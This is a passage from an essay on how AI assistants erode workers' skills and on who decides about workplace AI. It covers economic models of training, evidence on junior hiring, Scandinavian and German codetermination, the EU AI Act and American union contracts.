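Real labor markets are also less competitive than the one in Becker's model, which can make companies more willing to pay for general training. Singh and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Acemoglu and Pischke showing that companies may do so if skill raises a worker's output by more than it raises the wage she could earn elsewhere. If other airlines can't easily tell how good the mechanic is, they might offer her only $1,000 more. Her own airline can match that and keep the other $4,000, which covers the cost of training her.

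### What it costs to keep a fallback

In the mechanic's example, the cost and value of practice are fixed. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh and colleagues derive both from how good the AI is and how often it fails. Their model measures a worker's skill, s, and the AI's capability, α, as the share of a standard workload that each would complete correctly alone. The AI fails with probability π. The employer chooses h, the worker's engagement, from 0 (the AI does everything) to 1 (all the work goes through her). While the AI works, output is

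α + δh(s − α)

where δ is how far her involvement pulls the result towards her own level. If she is less good than the AI, s − α is negative and her involvement lowers output. When the AI fails, she works alone and output is s.

Her skill in the next period is

s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Here γ is how fast the worker's skill fades when the AI does the work, and φ is how fast she learns when she is involved. Learning also depends on π because, in the model, she learns from a mix of seeing the AI's good work and having to manage without it.

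For example, suppose an AI completes 90% of tasks and fails a fifth of the time, a worker completes 60%, and δ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3.

| Tasks completed out of 100 | Worker fully engaged | AI left to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Now, while the AI works | 75 | 90 |
| Now, when the AI fails | 60 | 60 |
| Now, on average | 72 | 84 |
| Next period, when the AI fails | 62.4 | 52.8 |

Engaging her means 12 fewer tasks completed in every 100 now. In the next period she completes 9.6 more tasks in 100 when the AI fails, but it fails only a fifth of the time, so the average gain is about two. An employer with these figures would let her skill fade unless failures were much more expensive than ordinary mistakes. But if δ were 0.05, engaging her would mean only 1.2 fewer tasks and could be worthwhile, depending on how much her pay rose with her skill. A developer who found a way for workers to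 practise without slowing the AI down could therefore lead employers to preserve skill out of self-interest.

To keep the worker's skill from falling, the employer would have to set engagement to at least γ/(φπ + γ), or 75%. In another example of Bainbridge's irony, the minimum would rise to 92% if the AI failed only 5% of the time.

If workers can't leave, the employer engages the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and a modest improvement in their skill adds little to their wages. The employer wants only an adequate fallback for the AI, so it lets the skills of its better workers decline towards that level. As the AI becomes more reliable, the employer cares less about the fallback and engages workers less.

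Worker mobility can reverse this. Singh and colleagues assume that companies pay the same market wage for the same skill, so they compete for staff by offering jobs that teach more. Companies gain most by attracting workers who are only slightly worse than the AI, because letting them do the work reduces output very little and the extra skill raises their future pay the most. The least skilled workers, who need practice most, may then get little of it.

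Competition for staff doesn't always lead to more practice. If workers pay little attention to what a job will teach them, mobility reduces engagement, as Becker would predict. The model's two initially identical companies can also end up behaving differently. In one numerical example, one company engages its workers fully, while the other doesn't engage its workers at all and later hires some of the people its rival has trained. The company that trains nobody earns 7.732 per worker, while its rival earns 7.465. But the AI in that example fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so the example doesn't show that free-riding usually pays.

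The model is theoretical, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. One is that people who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice. The airline pilots who could no longer navigate unaided give reason to question this. Another is that people learn more the further they are behind the AI, but the consultants who used AI for data science learned little from work far beyond their ability.

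### Why managers and developers might prefer automation

A company can also decide against preserving skill because skilled workers are expensive, which may have been a reason not to adopt record-playback. Acemoglu and colleagues call the extra pay that hard-to-replace workers earn "rents". Suppose a team produces $1 million a year, of which $600,000 goes to the workers and $400,000 to the owners. The workers could earn only $400,000 in other jobs, but the company pays them $200,000 more because it can't do without their knowledge. Now suppose a new system makes them easy to replace but lowers output to $900,000. If the company can then cut their pay to $400,000, the owners receive $500,000, which is $100,000 more than before, even though the team produces less.

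Surveillance can have a similar effect, because a manager who can watch everything has less need to motivate people by sharing profits with them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Teleperformance, a call center company in Colombia, used AI to analyse video from employees' homes. It logged people as idle when they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent their managers screenshots if they ate at their desks.

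Developers have other reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies have built their sales and expertise around automating work for large customers, and may see tools that keep experts involved as competition for their products. Start-ups often build on these companies' models or sell to them, so they face the same incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the pursuit of artificial general intelligence for the preference for automation. Workers can also add to the problem by resisting tools that require them to learn something new.

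Acemoglu and colleagues are open about how little of this anyone has measured.

| Claim | Evidence they offer |
|---|---|
| Companies target automation at tasks where workers earn rents | A 2026 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which also found that this lowered workers' earnings |
| Companies aren't adopting pro-worker AI | Their own "informal assessment" |
| Much current AI work aims at automation or general intelligence | Anecdotes, since "no authoritative estimates exist" |
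| Developers' existing business models hold back alternatives | Economic reasoning |
| The pursuit of general intelligence steers research | A suspicion, with a historical account in a 2023 book by Acemoglu and Johnson |

Only the first claim has quantitative support, and that evidence concerns automation generally rather than AI assistants. Acemoglu and colleagues also accept that pro-worker tools might be less profitable, or that developers may just be slow to offer them, in which case the market will catch up. The argument about general intelligence is the weakest of the five as a case of market failure. If AI will soon do most computer work alone, a developer who builds for that future has made a good forecast. The past year's rise in the Remote Labor Index makes that forecast look more reasonable than it did in February, when Acemoglu and colleagues wrote.

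Gans, like the American Enterprise Institute, wants anyone who favors intervention to identify a market failure first, and he finds it hard to connect Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis of incentives with their policy recommendations. The economics of training identifies a market failure more directly. When a mechanic leaves, the employer that paid to train her gets no return from her skill, while her next employer benefits from it without paying for the training.

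### When juniors can no longer pay with routine work

Singh and colleagues assume that employing a worker is always profitable, so they examine how much to involve her in the work but not whether to hire her, which is the more pressing question for beginners.

The economists Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, argue that juniors have traditionally exchanged menial work for training. A beginner usually can't afford to pay an expert to teach her, and a promise to pay later is hard to enforce, so she works for less than her output is worth. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The fees cover her salary and the time senior lawyers spend on her, and the firm has earned something from her even if she later leaves. If AI can review the contracts, clients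 have no reason to pay for her to do it. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

But AI also makes training more valuable, because a well-trained associate can do more with AI than without it. To find out which effect is larger, Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who produces only slightly more than the AI can alone. If the trained person produces more than e (about 2.718) times as much as the novice, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

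Suppose AI alone can do legal work worth $100,000 a year and a trained lawyer with AI produces $300,000. The ratio is 3, so the firm has as much reason to train people as before. Now suppose better AI raises these figures to $150,000 and $375,000. The lawyer adds more than before, $225,000 instead of $200,000, but the ratio has fallen to 2.5 and the guarantee no longer holds. Below the threshold, seniors have less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make it unprofitable altogether. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, so a law firm shouldn't read much into the difference between 2.7 and 2.8, but the example shows that better AI can threaten training even while it makes experts more productive.

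### Are companies hiring fewer beginners?

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

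Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew. The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Young workers lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge people can write down and teach, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on knowledge from practice. We would expect this pattern from Garicano and Rayo's argument.

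The difference also appeared in employment rather than base pay. If Becker's solution were working well, beginners in these occupations might have accepted lower pay and kept their jobs. The reason they didn't may be that salary bands are fixed, or that there is almost no wage at which employers still want beginners. The pay figures also exclude bonuses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they describe a pattern and don't show that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but reject the claim that AI is already displacing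 them. They were responding to an earlier version of the study, whose headline figure was 16%.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in American unemployment figures for June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed even though she isn't learning to program at work.

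In France, fewer young people are getting permanent jobs, but the data show no visible fall in total employment. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total number of employees. Fewer departures mean fewer openings for beginners, so part of the fall may have little to do with AI.

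In Canada it is even harder to blame AI for the shortage of jobs for young people. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. *The Weakest Link*, a report on young Canadians, found that vacancies had fallen especially sharply in the entry-level jobs where young people are concentrated, such as cashier and shelf stocker. Few of those jobs ever led to careers in law or programming. Researchers who studied only office work could therefore mistake a general shortage of youth jobs for an effect of AI.

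Even if AI caused the whole American gap, that would not prove that there will be too few experts. Companies may be hiring fewer beginners because they will need fewer experts. A temporary drop in hiring would also do limited damage. If a profession with 40-year careers took on a fifth fewer trainees for five years, it would end up only about 2.5% smaller. If the drop were permanent, the profession would eventually shrink by a fifth, and it could take decades to recover.

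### What a company can fix and what it can't

A company can deal with skill loss on its own if it pays for the resulting failures and its staff tend to stay. It can test employees without AI, schedule practice and reward those who stay. A software firm whose engineers can't repair its own product has a strong reason to do this. If managers neglect the problem because this quarter's output is easier to see than next year's skill, the owners can change what the company measures. The state has no obvious reason to intervene in such companies.

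Skill that workers take elsewhere is a better reason for intervention, provided that wages can't adjust and other employers need the skill. In the mechanic's case, a $500 subsidy would be enough to persuade the airline. But a government couldn't know each mechanic's chance of leaving, so it would also pay for a lot of training that airlines would have provided anyway. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs for certified training. Silicon Continent also suggests that competitors could share the cost of training through an industry consortium. If mechanics moved only between member airlines, the members together would keep the full $5,000. Law firms could form a similar consortium for associates, but each firm would be tempted to stay out and hire the people the others had trained.

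The case for rules is stronger where people outside the company bear the harm. An airline may judge correctly that pilots' practice isn't worth its cost to the company and still leave passengers at too much risk. Lawsuits and insurance make the airline pay for some of that risk, but probably not all of it. Regulators are therefore justified in requiring the skill itself, as they already do for pilots and reactor operators, even if no employee ever leaves.

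Developers' habits are a weaker reason to intervene. If employers wanted assistants that build skill and would pay for them, some developer would probably supply them, unless a few dominant companies could keep new competitors out. It makes sense to correct employers' incentives first and see whether developers follow.

None of this helps when managers want their workers to be easy to replace. They would turn down even free training, because a mechanic who knows the fleet better than anyone else can ask for more money. Subsidizing practice doesn't change that, so her skill will depend on whether she and her colleagues have any say in which system the airline buys.

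## Who decides: employers, workers, developers and the law

Norwegian metalworkers began asking for that kind of say in the late 1960s. Employers were bringing in numerically controlled machine tools, and local union branches wanted to know how these would affect their members' jobs. Their national union didn't know, so it set out to learn. Its efforts led to Norwegian employees' right, which they still have, to take part in designing the systems they work with.

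### The metalworkers' computing project

Kristen Nygaard, the research director of the Norwegian Computing Center, had helped design the programming language Simula and didn't want such tools to serve only owners and employers. He had lectured at the trade unions' school since 1967. In 1970 the metalworkers' congress resolved to oppose systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor", and the union applied for public research money. No union had sought funding for such a project before, according to *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009). The committee that handled the application met on the premises of the employers' organisation, which tried to move the project to researchers it preferred. The union refused, and work began in January 1971.

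At first the researchers planned to study control systems and write reports. Within months, Nygaard noticed that shop stewards, the workers' elected representatives, couldn't see how they would use the reports. The researchers then decided to count a report as a result only if it led the union or a local branch to do something. They wrote a textbook on planning and data processing, and workers at four companies used it to investigate questions of their own. Workers at Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer, evaluated a new control system, and those at a bicycle factory evaluated the plans for a new building. By the time the project ended in 1973, about 120 people had helped to write its eight reports.

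The next year, the tire maker Viking-Askim wanted a computer system to control production, and its workers asked Nygaard for help. They got what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which gave employees a right to information and a part in designing, introducing and using such systems. The national union and employer confederations agreed on a similar framework in 1975. In 1977 a Labour government with close ties to the unions put the idea into law. The law applied to every enterprise in Norway and to all planning and control systems, computerized or not.

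That right remains in the current law, Arbeidstilsynet's *Working Environment Act*, and few laws anywhere come closer to explicitly protecting skill and discretion. Employees must receive the training they need to understand the systems used to plan and perform their work, and they "shall take part in designing them". Employers must also organise jobs to allow "professional and personal development" and give people opportunities for self-determination and professional responsibility.

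Elgsaas and Hegna report that computers mostly entered Norwegian workplaces without conflict, and they credit much of this to the unions' involvement. Elgsaas sat on the metalworkers' steering committee, so he isn't a neutral judge, and a lack of conflict doesn't show that workers kept their skills. Conditions were also unusually good, since more than half of the Norwegian labor force belonged to a union in 1977. Even in Norway, the law doesn't determine what happens in a particular workplace. The research institute Fafo (2026), which surveyed and interviewed shop stewards between 2022 and 2025, expects the consequences of reorganization to depend largely on how well employers and unions cooperate locally.

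### Typographers with a cardboard printer

By 1980 some Scandinavian researchers thought bargaining over technology that others had designed wasn't enough, because existing machines often left too little room to organise work differently, whatever unions and employers agreed. The UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1986, tried to design new machines with the Nordic graphic workers' unions. Lundin (2005), in *Designing Democracy*, describes it as an attempt to build the unions' values about skill and quality into hardware and software. The Swedish Centre for Working Life, funded by a tax on employers' wage bills, provided most of the money.

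Graphic workers, who made up newspaper pages and prepared the pictures, risked losing both tasks to computers. The project put a few of them in a laboratory with computer scientists. The workers could hardly say what they wanted from a machine that didn't exist, so the team built mock-ups, including wooden mice and a cardboard laser printer, and projected slides to imitate a screen. The workers then acted out making up a page and could point out where the design got in their way.

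In 1983 the UTOPIA project published a list of requirements for new technology, which unions used in negotiations. The newspaper Aftonbladet tried out the image part of a text and image system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing. Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupation to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. But strong unions and Swedish labor law could explain that difference even if UTOPIA had no effect.

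Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who ran the project, recalled in *Co-operative Design* in 2000 that managers had opposed the unions' proposed changes in work, while unions had opposed the managers' proposed technology. Unions came to understand computers better and helped to change laws and agreements, but the work itself "did not really become more 'rewarding'". It became more rewarding later, when unions were weaker and managers had decided for themselves that they wanted skilled, involved employees.

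The project's methods were adopted more widely than its machines. Designers around the world now say they test rough prototypes with users early on, though some may not. But an employer can use these methods to find out which buttons confuse people without letting anyone question the purpose of the system. The typographers had a union behind them when they objected to a design, but employees invited to test a software company's prototype usually don't.

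### What a German works council can stop

German law gives employees a stronger position once the employer has chosen a system. Employees in any workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, which represents them and is legally separate from a union. Four parts of the Works Constitution Act matter most for AI. In 2021, parliament added the references to AI in sections 80 and 90.

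| Section | What the council gets | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 87 | A joint decision on devices that can monitor employees | A conciliation board decides |
| 90 | Early information and consultation on planned work processes, including the use of AI | The employer decides |
| 80 | An outside expert, at the employer's expense, when the council has to assess AI | A labor court can settle who and how much |
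| 97 | A joint decision on training, if new tasks outgrow employees' existing skills | A conciliation board decides |

Section 87 gives the council the most power. It covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", and the Federal Labor Court applies it to any device capable of monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. An assistant that records who asked what, and when, usually qualifies. If the employer switches it on without agreement, the council can ask a court to stop it. The conciliation board has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair, so the council can delay a system and change its terms but can't block it forever.

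This power depends on whether the employer can monitor workers, not on how the AI changes their work. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court considered a company that let employees use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own private accounts. The court refused the works council's request to have it blocked, partly because the employer couldn't see what employees typed and so couldn't monitor them. But an employee who has ChatGPT do her drafting loses the same practice whether she uses a private account or a company one.

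Section 97 comes closer to addressing skill, but it applies only when workers' existing skills are no longer sufficient for their jobs. If an airline introduces software too complicated for its mechanics to operate, the council can insist on training. If the software instead finds every fault and leaves the mechanics to replace parts, their skills are more than sufficient, so the section gives the council no right to insist on training, even though the job no longer keeps the mechanics in practice.

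A council can still bargain for scheduled hours of practice without AI. An employer who needs its consent on monitoring may agree to them to get the system running sooner. But the council's leverage would come from its right to consent to monitoring, and a conciliation board settling the monitoring dispute probably could not impose the practice hours.

### Do works councils change anything?

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the evidence on works councils and worker representatives on company boards in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022). They found that these had either no effect or small positive effects on workers and companies. One of their explanations is that the laws requiring such representation give workers little real authority. Another is that countries with these laws already had much informal consultation, so the laws added less.

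Studies disagree about whether workplaces with employee representation use more technology. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than others on average, but more if many of their employees did physically demanding work. Councils seem to welcome machines that reduce physical strain and to be warier of others. By contrast, Belloc, Burdin and Landini found that workplaces across Europe with employee representatives tended to use more advanced technologies. Stegmaier (2012) found that German works councils led companies to provide more training.

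Cause is hard to tell from effect here because employees choose whether to elect a council. They may do so when a company is in trouble, or because it is large and has always had one. These studies also measured equipment and training rather than what employees could do unaided, and a council can raise the number of training days without protecting anybody's judgment. Coverage is also limited, with councils in fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces, although those that have one are large enough to employ roughly two-fifths of the workers.

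### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies whether or not employees have organised. Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system is a "provider" and an organisation that uses one is a "deployer", so an employer is normally a deployer. Three of its articles concern what people know or can do.

Article 4 covers AI literacy, which means understanding AI well enough to make informed use of it and to be aware of its risks. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy. The EU weakened this duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they needn't guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made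 the change, justifies it on the grounds that strict duties didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

Even the original version would have done little to preserve a mechanic's skills. A half-day course on how language models make mistakes could count towards AI literacy. It would probably make her more cautious, but it wouldn't maintain her ability to trace an electrical fault.

Articles 14 and 26 go further, but only for systems the act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".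 But the deployer remains free to organise its own resources, as Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) shows.

An employer could therefore comply by keeping a few competent overseers while everyone else's skills decline. Suppose 40 doctors at a hospital use a high-risk diagnostic system and four of them oversee it. The act requires those four to be competent but sets no test of their competence. It also doesn't require the other 36 to remain able to diagnose without the system, or the hospital to prepare replacements for the four.

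The high-risk category includes software that filters job applications, allocates tasks according to people's behavior or evaluates their performance. It also includes AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. Many workplace assistants fall outside it. These generally include software that drafts contracts or writes code, although these are two of the jobs in which beginners seem most likely to miss out on practice.

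The rules for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. The same July regulation introduced a new timetable, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Articles 14 and 26 themselves did not change.

| Rule | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | February 2025 | In force, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk uses the act lists, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
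| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Once the rules apply, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The employer doesn't need their agreement, though the act lets countries such as Germany keep stronger rights for workers.

### Rules for algorithmic managers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning jobs, rating people or deciding who loses their account. An EU directive already regulates it for people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Platforms must have people with the competence and authority to override automated decisions, and only a person may close a worker's account. Workers' representatives can call in an expert, and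 a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workplaces. The request does not bind employers, because only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The Commission had planned a Quality Jobs Act for the end of 2026 and consulted unions and employers on whether it should cover algorithmic management.

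A law like this would mainly protect people from a machine's decisions about them. A courier could demand that a human review her dismissal, but she would have no new claim if the app chose every turn she took and she never learned the city. Taxi drivers used to be paid for knowing the city, until apps began choosing their routes too.

### American contracts and a vetoed bill

American employers must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions. But only about 10% of employees, and about 6% of those in private companies, belong to a union. For most workers, then, the employer decides alone unless a statute limits its choices.

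The best-known contract terms on AI come from the Writers Guild of America, whose film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The agreement that followed lets writers use AI if the company consents, but the company "can't require the writer to use AI software", according to the guild's summary. The company must also tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. AI can't count as a writer, so the company can't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay.

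These terms protect discretion quite directly. They also let writers keep practising, since someone who may refuse AI can go on writing her own first drafts. But they don't give beginners a first job or stop a studio from hiring fewer writers. They also protect writers only until the agreement ends. It ran to 1 May 2026, so the guild had to bargain over AI again within three years.

National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, lists the exercise of professional judgment among the rights that AI should respect. In New York, nurses won safeguards on AI in contracts that ended a strike at several large private hospitals in early 2026. A clause on clinical judgment matters when, for example, software flags a patient as low-risk and the nurse thinks he looks worse than an hour ago. If she can call a doctor without justifying herself to the software's owner, she has real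 discretion. But noticing the change in the patient takes skill, which a clause protecting her from discipline can't preserve.

California's legislature tried to cover workers without a union. In 2025 it passed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions and barred employers from relying only on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to harmless tools. The bill's author introduced a revised version in 2026. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Like the European proposals, these measures deal with the use of software to make decisions about workers, and neither SB 7 nor the Illinois law would require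 employers to preserve workers' skills.

Another California law is meant to protect patients. Since January 2025, a health insurer there may not let AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary; a qualified clinician has to decide. But a doctor who signed 60 refusals an hour would have only a minute for each, and her patients would get little more human review than the applicants whom a recruiter never saw.

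### What each party knows, and for whom it speaks

These laws and contracts all divide the decision among people who know different things.

| | Can decide | Knows best | Speaks mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the assistant behaves by default and what it records | How the model performs across many customers | Its owners and the companies that buy from it |
| Employer | Which system to buy, targets, staffing and paid practice | Costs, output and failures that come to its attention | Its owners, and customers who could leave |
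| Workers and unions | How to use the system within those targets, and more if they can bargain | Which advice is bad, and what they no longer practise | People who already have the job |
| Customers and patients | Whether to go elsewhere, if they can | Whether the result suited them | Themselves |
| Legislators and regulators | Minimum standards, tests and penalties | Accidents and complaints, often late | The public, at least in principle |

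No one has all the knowledge needed to decide well. A developer can publish a document describing how its model should treat users, but the developer doesn't see what happens in a hangar on a busy night. Mechanics see this but may not notice their own skill fading, and few employers measure that loss.

People who don't have the job yet are not represented in these negotiations. A union answers to its current members, who may prefer an assistant that does the dull tasks beginners used to learn from. Employers have an interest in future mechanics only as far as they expect to employ them. UTOPIA had a similar problem, because it designed page make-up tools with typographers although journalists also had a stake in who would lay out a page.

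Patients rarely take part in these decisions, and if they did, they might not put workers' skill ahead of an accurate result today. They also can't see which hospitals have doctors who could cope without the system. Hospitals could put patients on the committees that choose clinical software, though a couple of lay members would struggle to judge a supplier's claims.

Whoever pays for care may have more influence. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how American federal payments and penalties helped raise electronic health record use from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade after 2009. A public insurer could similarly ask hospitals to report how well their staff perform without AI, though some would try to game the measure.

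Buyers have also influenced developers directly. TCO, a Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, began certifying computers and screens that met its environmental standards. By 2000, according to Bødker and colleagues, more than 100 million people used equipment with the label, and most did not know that it came from a union. A label for AI assistants would be harder to run because an assistant's effect on skill takes months to measure and may change with the next update, whereas a laboratory can test a screen once.

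### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who is covered | Does it protect skill? | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian law | Employees throughout the country | Yes, in general terms | Employees complain, or the labor inspectorate investigates |
| German works council rights | Employees with a works council | Only when new tasks demand more of it | The council notices and goes to court |
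| EU AI Act | Overseers of high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | Only the overseers' competence | System logs, complaints or an inspection |
| Writers Guild agreement of 2023 | Writers under the contract | Indirectly, through a right to refuse AI | A writer objects and the guild takes up her case |
| California's SB 7 (vetoed) | Most workers in the state | No | A worker finds out and complains |

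Every route is weakest in the last column. Workers can easily tell when an employer has ordered them to use AI or introduced a system without consultation, but a lost skill comes to light only when somebody tests for it or something goes wrong. A Norwegian employee could argue that her job no longer allows professional development, but she would have little to show an inspector beyond her own impression.

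An agreement could fill that gap by requiring a regular test. For example, an airline and its mechanics might agree that each mechanic diagnoses ten old faults without AI every six months, in paid hours, and that both sides see the results for the whole group. If the share of correct diagnoses fell by more than an agreed amount, the airline would have to schedule more practice. The mechanics wouldn't have to prove what caused the fall, and the airline could still use any AI assistant it chose. German and Norwegian law would both allow such an agreement, and an ordinary American union contract could include the same terms.

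### When a say becomes a veto

Workers can use their influence over technology to keep others out of their jobs. In *Brothers* (1983), Cynthia Cockburn described the London newspaper compositors, who set type by hand and machine. Their unions had protected a real craft and high pay, but had also kept women out of the trade. When computers made typesetting more like office typing, the men were defending that exclusion as well as their craft and pay.

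Professions also resist changes that would let others do their work. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association has for decades resisted a wider role for nurse practitioners, although they can handle many tasks that only doctors used to do. Research on occupational licensing generally finds that it raises prices and has mixed effects on quality at best. The dockworkers' contract on the American East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated terminals until 2030. Importers and their customers bear any resulting delays or extra costs, though they had no vote on the contract.

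So it matters what workers ask for. Suppose the mechanics' union demands that only certified mechanics may use the AI assistant. Safety may partly justify this rule, but it also prevents juniors from taking on work they could now do well, and the union has an obvious interest in exaggerating the danger. If the union instead asks for two paid hours of practice a week, the airline pays for them, but nobody is kept from doing the work. Similarly, letting writers refuse AI for themselves doesn't stop other writers from using it.

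A neutral decision-maker also helps. A German works council that opposes a system for bad reasons has to persuade the chair of a conciliation board, whose own job is not at stake. The chair doesn't represent job applicants or patients either, but can at least ask how a restriction would affect them.

### When a say changes nothing

Consultation can also leave workers with no influence. Under section 90, a German employer must consult the works council early enough to consider its suggestions, but may then reject them all. Under the AI Act, the employer only has to inform workers. An employer that wants its mechanics to be easy to replace can therefore hear their objections and still install the Automator.

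Still, information can change a decision when the employer has made an honest mistake. A manager who believes that mechanics check every recommendation might reconsider the repair targets after hearing that they have 40 seconds to check each one. The metalworkers' project was useful partly because shop stewards who had studied a control system could explain what was wrong with it and no longer had to take the word of the employer's experts. Germany's rule on outside experts gives similar help to councils that have to assess AI.

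Knowledge doesn't help much if the two sides want different things, as UTOPIA's researchers found when managers turned down the unions' proposals. Workers then need some way to put pressure on the employer. The Hollywood writers went on strike, and a German works council can seek a court order that keeps a system switched off until the employer negotiates. A software team without a union has neither option, although its members may be able to leave for a company that lets them write more of their own code. The possibility of leaving gives little leverage to a junior who can't find a first job.
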